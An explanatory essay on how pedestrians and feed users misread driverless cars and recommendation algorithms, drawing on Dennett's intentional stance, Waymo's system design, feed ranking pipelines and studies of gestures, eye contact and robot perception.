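# How People Misread Driverless Cars and Recommendation Feeds, and What Designers Can Do About It

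## What people expect of drivers, driverless cars and feeds

Many people now deal with driverless cars and recommendation feeds every day. A driverless car drives on public roads with no human at the controls. A recommendation feed is a stream of posts or videos that software selects and orders for each user, like TikTok's For You page or the Facebook Feed. The two systems have little in common, but people approach both with habits they formed in dealing with other people. Those habits suit some parts of each system and mislead people about others.

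A pedestrian waits at a crossing without traffic lights. A car approaches and slows, but when she looks for the driver's face, she sees an empty seat. With a human driver, she would judge whether he had seen her, whether he meant to stop, and whether he would brake harder if she started walking. She would usually do this in about a second, hardly noticing that these are separate questions.

A man is scrolling through TikTok when a video about restoring antique clocks comes up. He owns no clocks and has never searched for any. If a friend had sent him the video, he could have asked what the friend had noticed about him, what the friend meant by it, and whether politely showing no interest would stop more clock videos from coming. He asks much the same questions about the feed.

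Even with a human driver, noticing, intent and response don't always go together. A driver who slows for a pothole may not have noticed the pedestrian at all. *Defining interactions* (Markkula, Madigan and colleagues, 2020), a framework for describing how road users deal with one another, separates signals about what a road user perceives from signals about how that road user will move. One of its examples is a driver who has seen a pedestrian and then deliberately avoids looking at her again, to make it plain that he will not yield. The framework counts an encounter as an interaction only if each party adjusts to the other. If a pedestrian waits while a car passes at unchanged speed and its driver gives her no visible attention, only she has adjusted, so the encounter is not an interaction.

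Schieben, Wilbrink and colleagues (2019), in *Designing the interaction of automated vehicles with other traffic participants*, drew up a similar list for designers of automated vehicles, including those with a person in the driver's seat. They argue that other road users need to know what the vehicle will do next, what it has perceived, whether it can cooperate over who goes first, and whether the vehicle or a human is driving. Pedestrians want to know early who is driving, because that tells them whether it is worth looking at the face of anyone behind the windscreen.

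### Signals on the street

Motion cues are the speed, braking, position and gaps from which others can infer what a vehicle will do. Researchers also call them implicit communication, which Markkula and colleagues define as behaviour that changes the road user's own movement or perception and that an observer can at the same time read as a signal. Braking for a pedestrian, for example, slows the car, and the pedestrian can read it as a signal. The signal doesn't have to be intended, because the definition depends on what an observer can infer. Explicit signals are acts or devices whose only purpose is to tell others something, such as a wave, a flash of the headlights or a lit message. They are not always clearer than motion cues. Schieben and colleagues point out that a headlight flash can invite another driver to go first at a narrow stretch of road but can be a warning elsewhere.

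A driver's gaze is also implicit communication. He turns his head to see the pedestrian, and she can watch him do it. With eye contact, however often it really happens at a crossing, each also sees that the other is looking. Markkula and colleagues observe that a driverless car's sensors do not visibly point at what they detect, which leaves movement as the car's only implicit communication. From the kerb, a car that has detected the pedestrian looks the same as one that has missed her until one of them brakes.

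Engineers have tried to fill the gap with external human-machine interfaces (eHMIs), which are lights, screens, projections or sounds that an automated vehicle uses to communicate with the people around it. *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026) mentions proposals including light bars, projected crosswalks, text and robotic eyes, and two examples that have moved beyond the laboratory. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, has tried out a dome on the roof of its cars, and Mercedes-Benz has won approval for turquoise marker lights for automated driving. These devices do not all address the same uncertainty. A turquoise light can show a pedestrian that software is driving, but she may still not know whether the software has detected her.

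### How a driverless car perceives, predicts and plans

Waymo describes its system as working in steps. Before its cars operate in a new area, the company maps it in detail, including lane markers, kerbs, stop signs and crosswalks. The car's computer then matches live sensor data against this map to work out exactly where the car is. Lidar sensors around the body fire laser pulses and time their return to measure the three-dimensional shape of the surroundings. Cameras (29 of them on Waymo's Jaguars) read signs and the colours of traffic lights. Radar measures distance and speed, even in rain and fog. The software uses all this data to pick out objects and classify them, for example as cyclists, vans or pedestrians.

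Next, the software generates many possible paths for each road user, taking into account that a cyclist moves differently from a car or a person on foot. In some of the paths it generates for the woman at the crossing, she walks in front of the car. The software then plans a path, speed and steering movements for the car that are safe given these predictions. It does this in real time, so if she puts a foot on the road, her likely paths change and the plan changes with them. The car therefore responds to where she is and how she is moving, and she doesn't need to catch anyone's attention.

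The steps are less separate in the software than in the description. In Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one large model both predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's own path, and a separate onboard layer then checks that path. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), this layer tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law and blocks any that breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo also uses a model trained on both images and language for scenes that need interpretation, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand after a collision. Waymo considers this model too slow for real-time control, so the model supplies hints to the faster part of the system.

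Waymo's software can interpret some hand signals in some settings, such as a police officer's, but that doesn't mean it will interpret a pedestrian's casual "after you" from the kerb. She can only find out by waving and watching what the car does.

Companies disagree about how much of this structure a car needs. Some of Waymo's competitors rely on a single "end-to-end" network that turns raw sensor data into driving commands without separate stages. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, argues that this adds risk, because even the best models make things up and a car on the road cannot start again. Waymo has a commercial reason to say so. The choice of design also affects what it means to say a car "noticed" something. If the software keeps a list of objects, an engineer can check afterwards whether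 a pedestrian was on it. An end-to-end network may have no such list, which makes it harder to say what it noticed.

### Driver assistance is a different thing

Many ordinary cars can steer, brake and accelerate for long stretches, and they can look driverless from the pavement. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) provides the standard terms for the difference, sorting driving automation into six levels from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Level 1, the car helps with either steering or speed. At Level 2, it handles both together, and the human must watch the road throughout. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a public handout, tells the person in the driver's seat that "you are driving" whenever such features are on, even with feet off the pedals. At Level 3, the system drives, but a human must be ready to take over when prompted.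 At Level 4, the system drives within a limited area and everyone on board is a passenger. At Level 5, it can drive without those limits on area.

Waymo's taxis are Level 4. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, sums up Levels 0 to 2 as "You Drive, You Monitor" and states that no vehicle on sale in the United States is fully automated. So an advanced motorway mode in a car that someone has bought is driver assistance, however it is marketed.

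Whether a car is driverless or only has driver assistance determines whom a pedestrian is dealing with. In a car with driver assistance, the person in the driver's seat is responsible for what happens and can overrule the software, so it makes sense for the pedestrian to look for that person's face. Doing the same with a driverless taxi is pointless and can do harm. Schieben and colleagues worry that people outside an automated vehicle will mistake a passenger's gesture or movement for a driver's signal, although the passenger has no control over the car.

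### How a feed chooses what to show

The process that selected the feed user's clocks has more stages than the phrase "the algorithm" suggests. A paper on the design of algorithmic feeds from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University, finds that the major platforms it compares all use the same three-stage pipeline. Software first gathers candidates, from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of posts. It then scores each one, largely by predicting what this user will do if the post appears. Finally, it orders the feed mostly by score, with adjustments for variety and for the platform's own purposes.

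In one such pipeline, described in Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a lightweight model cuts the pool to about 500 posts, further models predict which of them the user will find relevant and valuable, and the system ranks the 500 by score. Meta's *Facebook Video AI system* describes the basis for ranking more plainly, as a prediction of which videos a person is most likely to engage with. Engagement means recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, shares and viewing time.

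A feed can consider posts from people the user doesn't know. On X, formerly Twitter, the For You feed mixes posts from accounts a person follows with posts that software finds elsewhere, and one model based on xAI's Grok ranks them all, according to the notes to its published code (X, 2026). TikTok says that if two users have engaged with two of the same videos, its system may predict that one will also like a third video from the other's history. This kind of inference could easily have put the clocks in the man's feed. He would not find the full reason in his own history, because part of it would be in a stranger's.

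Platforms say their goal is to show people what interests them, but they predict engagement instead because it is easier to record. They could ask users after every video whether they liked it, but according to the Knight First Amendment Institute paper, no platform is known to do this. TikTok shows one video at a time until the user swipes, so it can measure how long the user watches each one. YouTube combines predicted viewing time with an estimate of how much the viewer will value the video, to try to get closer to what interests them. Feeds also depend on factors that have little to do with the user's tastes. Facebook's score for a post includes the engagement it might get from other people if the user shares it. Leaked TikTok documents describe "heating", in which staff push selected videos into feeds to reach a set number of views.

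TikTok (2022) introduced a button labelled "Why this video", which gives reasons such as the user's past activity on the app. Such a reason may well be correct, but it is too general to answer the man's question about the clocks.

### A shared street and a hidden feed

The pedestrian is in the same place as the car, so she can see the road and the car's distance and speed, which are most of the facts its plan depends on. A heavy vehicle has to slow down before it stops, so its movement shows its plan even if nobody designed a signal. She also learns within seconds whether she guessed correctly what the car would do.

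A feed has no body and shares no physical setting with its user, who sees its output but not the viewing times, strangers' histories and business adjustments behind it. If he swipes past the next four clock videos and they stop coming, his swiping may be the cause, or the platform may have changed its ranking that week. Companies do not always announce major changes, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. Publishing the code helps less than one might hope. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, researcher Gregor Wiedemann judges the newer release less transparent than it first appears, because a trained model now controls the selection, whereas the code of earlier versions openly showed some preferences. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* also argues that people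 too readily treat feeds as black boxes when much is known about how they operate. Both can be right, because the general method is public knowledge but the reason a user saw a particular video on a particular evening usually is not.

Interests differ as well. A driverless taxi company wants its passenger to arrive promptly, which may delay a pedestrian by a few seconds, but the company and the pedestrian both want to avoid a collision, which is what matters most to her. A feed company sells its users' attention to advertisers. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist, writes in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them* that business models drive the design of feeds, and the Knight First Amendment Institute paper calls their algorithms "optimized to be good for advertisers first and users second". That is a critic's summary, and people often enjoy what they watch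 for a long time. But selling attention doesn't guarantee that they will, and users cannot tell from the screen whether a video served their interests or someone else's.

People have little information about how these systems work, so they form folk theories, which are informal beliefs based on using a system and hearing about it. A user might tell friends that he has "poisoned" his YouTube recommendations by watching a few odd videos, or that TikTok has "figured him out". Folk theories can be right about the main point even when they are crude, as the poisoning theory is, since what a person watches does affect the predictions.

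### Misreading and unfamiliarity

A misreading is a wrong expectation about what a system perceives, aims at or responds to. A pedestrian misreads a driverless car if she takes the empty driver's seat to mean that nothing has detected her. She also misreads it if she waves and steps out, assuming that the wave means the car will let her cross. The two mistakes have very different consequences. Drivers can misread the car too. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving*, imagine an automated vehicle that waits the required three seconds at a stop sign. The drivers around it wonder why it does not go and look for a reason in the traffic, but the car is only following the rule.

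Unfamiliarity is a lack of experience. Someone who has never met a driverless car may hesitate at the kerb without any particular belief about it, and a few crossings will probably end the hesitation. A misreading is a mistaken belief, and experience does not reliably correct it. For example, a commuter may always look for a nod from whoever is sitting in a driverless taxi before he crosses. Somebody usually seems to nod and the car always stops, so after a hundred crossings he is surer than ever that the passenger is letting him go.

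People can correctly predict what a driverless car will do without knowing how it works, or while talking about it as if it had a mind, so neither is misreading. A pedestrian who has never heard of lidar and thinks "it wants to let me cross" has the right expectation if the car is yielding. Philosophers call this way of predicting behavior the intentional stance, and it can work whether or not the thing has wants.

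People can check a belief about a driverless car against what the car does. But if the man with the clocks decides that the feed is trying to sell him one, he may be misreading it or he may have noticed a promotion. Only the company has the records that would show which, so neither he nor anyone studying him can tell.

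## Theories and laboratory tests of how people read minds into machines

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three strategies, or stances, for predicting what a thing will do, one of which is the intentional stance. His main example was a computer that plays chess, but a driverless car would also work, such as one that is 15 metres from a crossing, travelling at 30 km/h and slowing down.

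People who take the physical stance predict what a thing will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. If the car loses three metres per second of speed every second, it needs a little under 12 metres to stop, so it will halt about three metres short of the crossing. That holds only if the braking stays constant, which depends on the car's computer. Predicting the computer's behaviour by physics would mean tracing the electrical signals through its chips, which Dennett thought possible in principle but pointless in practice. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, as when a mechanic sees a leaking brake line and warns that the car won't stop.

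Someone who takes the design stance predicts what a thing will do from how it is meant to work, ignoring the physics. An engineer who knows that a driverless car's software slows for anyone likely to walk into its path can predict that the car will stop. She doesn't need to know the state of the brake fluid, but her prediction fails if a part is broken. People routinely take this stance toward lifts and traffic lights. A pedestrian can't take it toward a driverless car unless she knows the car's design, and even that may not be enough. Dennett remarked that the best chess programs of his day had become too complex for even their designers to predict this way.

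From the intentional stance, the pedestrian treats the car as a rational agent. She assumes it has certain information and goals, and works out what it would be sensible for it to do. She reasons that the car has seen her and is trying not to hit anyone, so it will stop. She reaches the same conclusion as an engineer would, but in a fraction of a second and without analyzing the car's design.

The intentional stance takes a pedestrian little effort because she has practised it on people all her life and can ignore the details that differ from one car to the next. She makes the same prediction whether the software keeps a list of detected objects or runs as a single network. Her prediction is usually right because engineers have built the car to pursue the goal she ascribes to it. Dennett thought the stance works when there is reason to assume good design and the physical and design stances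 are impractical, and both conditions normally hold at a crossing. He called this "conceptually innocent" anthropomorphising because it carries over only the ideas of rationality, perception and action, and he allowed that the perception might work by radar.

### When the intentional stance misleads

A prediction from the intentional stance can fail if it attributes the wrong information or goals to the machine. A pedestrian may assume that a car has detected her when a parked van hides her from its sensors, or that it is slowing to let her cross when it is slowing to pick up a passenger. Dennett also warned that goals and information sometimes don't determine one best move, as when two road users reach a narrow gap together and either could reasonably go first. The prediction can also fail because of a design flaw, such as software that brakes for a drifting plastic bag when a sensible driver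 would not.

Most of these errors do no harm if she discovers them in time. The stance can seriously mislead her only if the car's information or goals differ from those she attributes to it and nothing in its behaviour reveals the difference before she acts.

Dennett also described how people respond when a prediction about someone fails. If an acquaintance does something odd, they first revise their assumptions about what he knew (he must not have heard) or how much he wanted something, and only later doubt that he is rational. This habit helps pedestrians. When a car fails to slow, a pedestrian concludes that it hasn't detected her and steps back, which is the right thing to do even if the real cause is a fault.

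The habit is less useful to the man with the clock videos. He first supposes that the feed knows something he never told it, or that someone wants to sell him a clock. The software may have made a poor guess, but if Dennett is right about the order in which people revise their assumptions, he will think of that explanation last.

### How people explain what a self-driving car does

Dennett argued from examples, while Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) ran two linked studies with American participants to test how people explain a self-driving car's behaviour (*People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*).

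In the first study, 54 people each watched seven of 14 short animations of traffic seen from above, with one car coloured blue. In one scene, the blue car turned right past a building that blocked its view and then stopped for pedestrians at a crossing. In another, it braked sharply when a ball rolled out from behind a truck, followed by a child. The researchers told participants where the blue car was heading and asked them to describe what it did, explain why it did this and not something else "to reach its goal", explain how the scene influenced it, and say what changes to the scene would have made it act differently. Half the participants read throughout that the blue car was a "self-driving car", while the other half read only "car".

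In the second study, 382 other people rated 986 of these explanations, which excluded the plain descriptions. Each person rated 13 explanations of one scene. They judged on a five-point scale how far each explanation dealt with the car's goals, desires or intentions. They also judged how far it dealt with other road users or with the road layout and traffic law. Their ratings of whether it was satisfying, complete and detailed enough made up a single quality score, and they separately rated whether it helped them judge when to trust the car.

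The explanations received similar ratings for purpose and quality whether the writers had read "self-driving car" or "car". For both ratings, the data were about fifty times more likely if the label had no effect than if it had one. Explanations that raters saw as citing goals, desires or intentions scored higher for quality and trust, and this feature predicted both scores better than any other.

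People still accept mechanical explanations. Answers about how the scene influenced the car scored as well as answers about its goal, and both scored only slightly higher than answers about what might have changed its behaviour. Nearly three-quarters of the rated explanations mixed at least two kinds. People also mentioned purpose unprompted, with 138 of the 361 plain descriptions containing phrases such as "wait to" or "in order to". That count overstates how readily people see purpose, because it includes "have to" and "need to", which can refer to a traffic rule as easily as to an aim, and because everyone already knew the car's destination.

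Gyevnar and colleagues conclude that people have no qualms about ascribing beliefs, desires and intentions to self-driving cars. Their evidence is good for goals but weaker for beliefs, because the raters' scale did not mention beliefs. Some participants referred to what the car had perceived. One wrote that the blue car "saw the crossing and slowed down", but the researchers classed seeing the crossing as a mechanical cause. The comparison of human and machine also depends on what participants pictured when they read the word "car". Most probably pictured a human driver, but the instructions did not specify one.

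### Is it only a manner of speaking?

Gyevnar and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may have found it convenient to reason as if the car had a mind without thinking that it had one. Similarly, when people say that a car "doesn't want to start today", nobody takes them to believe that it has desires.

For Dennett, it hardly matters whether one speaks of a driverless car's beliefs or of its stored data, since the prediction comes out the same. But the difference can matter at a crossing. A pedestrian who uses "it wants to let me cross" as shorthand for "it is going to stop" expects the car only to stop. One who means the words more literally may also expect the car to understand a wave, or to be patient while she goes back for a dropped glove. Researchers can tell the two apart by checking whether the attribution affects anything else they think or do.

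In *Human Interpretation of Goal-Directed Autonomous Car Behavior*, Petrovych, Thellman and Ziemke (2018) showed 49 people in Sweden captioned pictures of a car in eight situations, several of which involved giving way to a pedestrian or cyclist. For 26 participants, the pictures showed a driver at the wheel, and for the other 23 the seat was empty. On a seven-point scale, the two groups rated the car's behaviour as about equally intentional on average (4.32 with a driver and 4.42 without). But they rated negative behaviours as more intentional when the car was driverless. People may be readier to excuse a driver's lapse than a machine's because they suppose a machine does what its makers built it to do.

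Participants agreed with one another less about the driverless car on seven of the eight measures, which matters more for pedestrians than the averages do. For one measure, participants judged whether someone or something in the car's surroundings caused its behaviour. Agreement on this was 0.64 for cars with drivers, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and −0.10 for driverless cars, which means there was none. So people could easily say that a driverless car was pursuing a goal, but they disagreed about what around it was affecting its behaviour. The study was small, and four of the 23 people shown an empty seat said they hadn't noticed that it was empty, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

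In an experiment reported in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, Thellman and de Graaf showed 155 people a video of someone trying to trick Pepper, a humanoid robot, by moving a ball from one cup to another while the robot looked away. Nineteen per cent attributed the robot's behaviour to its knowing that the person was deceiving it. This would be a second-order belief, a belief about someone else's beliefs or intentions, and Thellman and de Graaf doubt that robots have any. The participants who ascribed it were less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a bargaining task. That is hard to explain if they were only speaking figuratively, although suspicious people may be more likely both to suspect deception and to refuse bad offers. A pedestrian who waves a driverless car on also needs it to have something like a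 second-order belief, because it must register that she has seen it and is choosing to wait.

Evidence on wording favours the shorthand view, though only indirectly. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave people several pages to read about either recommendation systems or large language models. One version of the text about recommendation systems called them "smart engines" that make predictions, while the other called them "complex sets of algorithms" that companies use to make predictions. Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI does harm, whether humans might lose control of it, and its effects on jobs and society. With 815 participants in all, the study found that human-like wording apparently made no substantial difference to people's views, at least in one sitting. A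 separate text about catastrophic risks from AI did shift their views, so the questions could detect a change. However, none of the questions asked whether a recommendation system knows or wants anything.

Most people probably use this language loosely most of the time, while a minority mean more by it. What people say about machines is therefore a poor guide to what they expect of them. Asking people to predict what a machine will do next is a better test.

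### What has the robot seen?

A perceptual belief is something an agent knows about its surroundings from perceiving them, such as that a pedestrian is standing at the kerb. To predict a robot from the intentional stance, a person needs a rough idea of its perceptual beliefs. In *The Perceptual Belief Problem*, Thellman and Ziemke argue that people often can't form one because most don't understand how robots perceive. People have less difficulty with each other because they can assume that other people's eyes and ears work much like their own.

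Thellman and Ziemke (2020), in *Do You See what I See?*, ran four experiments with 155 participants, adapting the false-belief task that psychologists use to find out whether children understand that others can be mistaken. In the videos, a robot named Pepper faced two baskets, one of which held a ball. When the experimenter asked where the ball was, Pepper pointed with one arm. Then a curtain closed in front of the robot, and the experimenter silently moved the ball to the other basket before asking again. An eye tracker recorded which arm the viewer looked at before the robot moved. A glance at the arm on the side of the original basket meant the viewer expected Pepper to have missed the switch.

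Thirty viewers saw an opaque curtain. Only 13 of them looked at either arm in time to count, and 11 of those expected the robot to be wrong about the ball, as a person would be. Another 30 saw a transparent curtain, through which a person could have watched the switch. Their ten usable glances split six to four, which is close to chance. Viewers seem to have assumed that Pepper had human limits but were unsure whether it had human abilities, although ten glances are too few to rule out a moderate tendency either way.

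In the second experiment, the curtain was opaque but the containers made distinctive noises, so a person behind it could have worked out where the ball had gone. According to Thellman and Ziemke, all eight viewers with a usable glance assumed that the robot could work it out too. That would be a demanding inference for a robot, which would have to link each sound to a container and understand why the sound mattered. There is reason to doubt the finding, because the results section gives the arm that would imply the opposite, and only the paper's interpretation makes sense of the results.

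The third experiment tested whether people learn. Viewers from the first experiment went on to watch five trials in which Pepper did the reverse of what a human would do. It pointed to the right basket from behind the opaque curtain and to the wrong one from behind the transparent curtain. Of the usable predictions, 26% were correct on the first trial, 64% on the second, and between 69% and 75% on the later trials. Most of the improvement came after a single surprise, and about a quarter of the predictions stayed wrong.

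It is less clear what the viewers had learned. A viewer who sees Pepper succeed from behind an opaque curtain may decide that it can see through cloth, or may just note that it always points at the ball. Both ideas give the right prediction for the next trial, but they give different predictions in a new situation, such as when the ball leaves the room. Similarly, a pedestrian who has seen twenty driverless taxis stop at her usual crossing knows that they stop there, but may have no idea whether they would detect her between parked cars.

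In the last experiment, about half of 65 new participants read a line of text before each trial, for example that this robot could see through structures that are opaque to humans. They predicted correctly 63% of the time, against 44% for those who read nothing. Thellman and Ziemke conclude that verbal information may not help much, because the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.106). But with only 74 usable predictions, the result is almost as consistent with a useful effect as with no effect, and the text did help significantly on the opaque-curtain trial. It is safer to conclude that a sentence of explanation may help, but that this experiment was too small to show how much.

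In a typical trial, only 38% of participants gave a usable glance, so these figures are all based on a few dozen people at most. Pepper also has a head and eyes, which encourage people to assume that it sees as they do. Thellman and Ziemke expect their findings to hold for robots of other shapes, but they tested only Pepper. If people make the same assumption about a driverless car, they will underestimate how well it sees in the dark, where lidar works as well as it does in daylight, and overestimate how well it understands gestures.

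### Does the feed know its user?

Experiments that draw a curtain in front of a machine and track which way it points can't be done with a feed. The best recent evidence on whether people credit feeds with knowledge and motives comes from interviews and surveys, so it covers what people say more than what they predict.

Some TikTok videos open with a line such as "if you're seeing this, it's meant for you". *Algorithmic conspirituality*, by Kanthawala, Cotter and colleagues, analyses such videos and names the belief behind them, which is that algorithms can know users intimately and bring them a personally meaningful message at exactly the right moment. Some creators add that the video has no hashtags, which removes one ordinary explanation of how it reached the viewer. But the videos show only that creators expect the idea to appeal to people, not that viewers believe it.

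The researchers therefore turned to viewers. *If you're reading this, it's meant for you* draws on interviews and focus groups with 25 TikTok users and describes their attitude as "reflexive ambivalence". Kelley Cotter of Penn State University, one of the researchers, explained in Penn State News' *Q&A* that everyone they interviewed understood to some degree that TikTok's For You page is a computational process, but some still felt at times that a higher power was speaking through it. This usually happened when a video suited them extraordinarily well, when they were emotional, or when they already held spiritual beliefs. They didn't much want to believe it, and one called the idea "goofy". Cotter compares this attitude to the way people read horoscopes.

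These users roughly understood the mechanism and still felt that something behind the feed knew them, so knowing that a feed is software doesn't reliably remove the impression. Unpredictability seems to encourage it. *Whoever needs to see it, will see it* (De, Cotter and colleagues, 2025), based on interviews with 14 creators of these videos, starts from the observation that users often see algorithms as mystical because they can't predict them. We would expect this from Dennett's account, in which people turn to the intentional stance when they can't predict a thing from its design. But we can't tell from 25 users how common the feeling is, and interviewers who ask about mystical experiences are likely to hear about them.

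A less exotic form of this attribution appears in *Putting trust to the test*, for which Schellewald (2025) interviewed 30 young adults in the UK every three months for a year. They spoke of "the TikTok algorithm" as a single entity and treated it as a partner they could trust to varying degrees. That partner is partly their own invention, because several models and the platform's staff all affect what appears. Schellewald did the fieldwork in 2020 and 2021, mostly with well-educated, middle-class people, and others may relate to their feeds differently.

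Motives are separate from knowledge, and the best evidence on them covers far more people. Maragh-Lloyd, Stoldt and colleagues (2025), in *They're trying to influence me to gain the more acceptable viewpoint*, interviewed 29 politically engaged social media users and surveyed 1,100. Most saw personalisation as a functional process that platforms use to try to deliver relevant information. A small but vocal number said the algorithms serve an ideological agenda. The "they" in the title seems to mean people or a company run by people. Users who ascribe motives to a feed in this sense aren't reading a mind into software, because companies do have aims.

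Ascribing a mind to a feed is very different from ascribing one to a moving body. A pedestrian infers from how a car moves that it knows something about the street, such as that she is standing at the kerb. A feed user infers from how well a video suits him that the feed knows something about him, such as that he is lonely or thinking of leaving his job. A good match is weak evidence of this, because it may come from strangers' viewing histories, and a few of the hundreds of videos he scrolls past will suit him by luck. He is also less sure whose mind he is dealing with. The pedestrian has one car in front of her, while he may be thinking of the software, the company, its staff or, in Cotter's interviews, a higher power.

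### What the theory predicts

Together, Dennett's account and the experiments lead to expectations that observations on streets and feeds could contradict. For driverless cars, they are these:

- Most people will cross in front of a driverless car much as they would in front of any other, as long as it slows and stops in the usual way. The intentional stance needs a visible goal, and a braking car supplies one with or without a driver. If many people refused to cross in front of a car that had plainly stopped for them, this would be wrong.
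- Hesitation will concentrate at moments when the car's movement doesn't show what it has detected, for example when it creeps forward or stands still at a junction. A signal that the car has detected someone should help most at those moments and add little once the car is braking hard.
- At first, people will assume that the car perceives roughly as a human driver does. Some will wave and expect the car to understand, and some will think that it can't detect them in the dark.
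- After a few encounters, people will predict the car much better in situations they have already seen, but not necessarily in new ones.

For feeds, where the user sees only the output, the expectations are less comforting:

- Many users will credit the feed with knowing them, above all after a striking hit, and this will include people who can explain that software is predicting what they will watch.
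- Users will disagree about the feed's motives more than pedestrians disagree about a car's, because nothing on the screen settles the question.
- Long use will teach people crude ways to steer a feed, such as liking more of what they want to see. It won't make them much better at saying why a particular post appeared.
- If "it knows me" is only shorthand, people who say it will use the feed in the same way as people who don't. If they start hiding interests or avoiding certain videos because of what they think the feed knows, they mean it more literally.

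## Eye contact and gestures in ordinary traffic

Road authorities have long told pedestrians to look for the driver's eyes. In 2013, Alberta's transport department advised people to "make eye contact with drivers before you cross the street", and the driver handbooks of California and Arizona have given similar advice. An empty driver's seat makes eye contact impossible, but pedestrians lose less than they think if they decide mostly by something else. Studies of ordinary traffic, where every car has a driver, can show how much pedestrians rely on eye contact.

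### How often people signal

For *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*, Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2020) placed observers at six sites in Leeds, Athens and Munich where people crossed without traffic lights. The speed limit was 50 km/h, except on one pair of approaches in Munich. One observer watched a pedestrian who seemed about to cross, and another watched the driver of an approaching vehicle. The observers made 989 observations on weekdays in November and December 2017. Of these, 701 counted as interactions because the pedestrian and the vehicle reached the same stretch of road at about the same time.

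Hardly anyone made an explicit signal. No driver honked at any site, and only two flashed their headlights.

| Site | Pedestrian gestured | Driver gestured | Driver flashed lights | Vehicle slowed for the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds junction | 8 of 199 | 3 of 138 | 1 of 196 | 59 of 200 |
| Athens junction | 9 of 211 | 5 of 168 | 1 of 211 | 36 of 211 |
| Munich junction | 4 of 107 | 5 of 50 | 0 of 107 | 23 of 107 |
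| Munich traffic island | 9 of 87 | 3 of 53 | 0 of 87 | 10 of 87 |
| Munich jaywalking site | 0 of 25 | no data | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Munich zebra crossing | 8 of 71 | 3 of 66 | 0 of 71 | 52 of 71 |

Overall, about 5% of pedestrians and 4% of drivers gestured. The figure for drivers is less certain, because the observers have no record of the driver's hands for about a third of the interactions. But gestures would still be uncommon even if the true rate were double.

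About 89% of pedestrians looked towards the approaching vehicle or its driver. The observers dropped eye contact from their checklist after a trial run because they couldn't establish it with certainty. The counts are good evidence that waves, flashes and horns are rare on such streets, but they don't show how often pedestrians and drivers make eye contact.

The researchers also questioned 144 pedestrians at the three junctions just after they had crossed. About half of those in Leeds and Athens said they had used no information from the driver. In both cities, people ticked a larger share of the listed vehicle cues, such as speed, distance and braking, than of the driver cues. In Munich there was no clear difference, but only 14 people answered there. Across the sample, 27% said they had used eye contact to show that they meant to cross, and 27% said the driver had made eye contact with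 them. Both figures are much higher than the share who waved.

Dey and Terken (2017), in *Pedestrian interaction with vehicles*, used video instead of roadside observers to code how pedestrians and drivers behaved in busy traffic, where the two had to settle quickly who would go first. About 96% of the pedestrians made no gesture towards a driver, and none of the drivers gestured to a pedestrian. Dey and Terken concluded that eye contact plays no major role and that pedestrians rely more on how vehicles move. Their finding on gestures is firmer than their finding on eye contact, since someone coding a video can seldom see where both people are looking.

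### Looking in order to see

A pedestrian may look at a driver to find out something, such as whether he has noticed her, or to tell him something, usually that she wants to cross. AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues (2019), in *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers*, point out that the phrase "eye contact" blurs these two purposes. They tested whether pedestrians can read drivers' eyes and left aside the difficult question of whether pedestrians try to.

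The researchers recruited 360 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and kept the answers of 357. Before the test, 66% said they try to make eye contact with the driver when crossing at a crosswalk without traffic lights, and 79% believed that pedestrians can see through a windscreen well enough to do so.

Participants then looked at photographs of one approaching car, taken from an adult's eye level at six distances from 5 to 30 metres. Each person saw the car in one of nine lighting conditions, including sunshine, shadow, glare and night. Half had to say whether there was a driver in the car, and the other half whether the driver was looking straight ahead or at the camera. Everyone could also answer that they couldn't see.

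People answered "can't see" 87% of the time when asked where the driver was looking. Even at 5 metres the figure was 60%, and at 15 metres it was 91%. People who did give a direction were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so only about one answer in fourteen was both definite and correct. It was easier to tell whether there was a driver at all, but 71% of those answers were still "can't see".

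AlAdawy and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 20 mph. It covers about 9 metres per second, so if it doesn't slow down, it will reach a pedestrian 30 metres away in a little over three seconds. An adult walking at a normal pace needs about five seconds to cross two ordinary lanes, and pedestrians don't usually accept a gap as short as three seconds. Anyone who crosses ahead of this car must therefore have decided to do so when it was more than 30 metres away. At 30 metres, viewers said in more than 90% of answers that they couldn't see whether there was a driver, so a pedestrian who crosses in such a gap can't have been relying on the driver's eyes.

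The example assumes that the car keeps its speed, but a pedestrian may instead be waiting for a car to give way. Suppose the same car starts braking evenly 30 metres from her and stops 5 metres short of her. It takes about five and a half seconds to stop and spends the last two and a half within 10 metres of her. She may then be able to see where the driver is looking, if the light is good. But she has already watched the car slow down for three seconds, so the driver's gaze mostly confirms what she expects.

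#### How far to trust the photographs

Several features of the test probably made drivers harder to see than they are on the street. A camera picks up less than the eye does in a dark interior behind bright glass, and many participants must have viewed the photographs on screens that couldn't show all the detail. Still pictures also leave out head movements, which people notice more easily than a fixed pose. The 87% is an average over nine conditions that gives night, glare and sunset the same weight as sunshine, so someone who walks mostly on overcast afternoons might do better.

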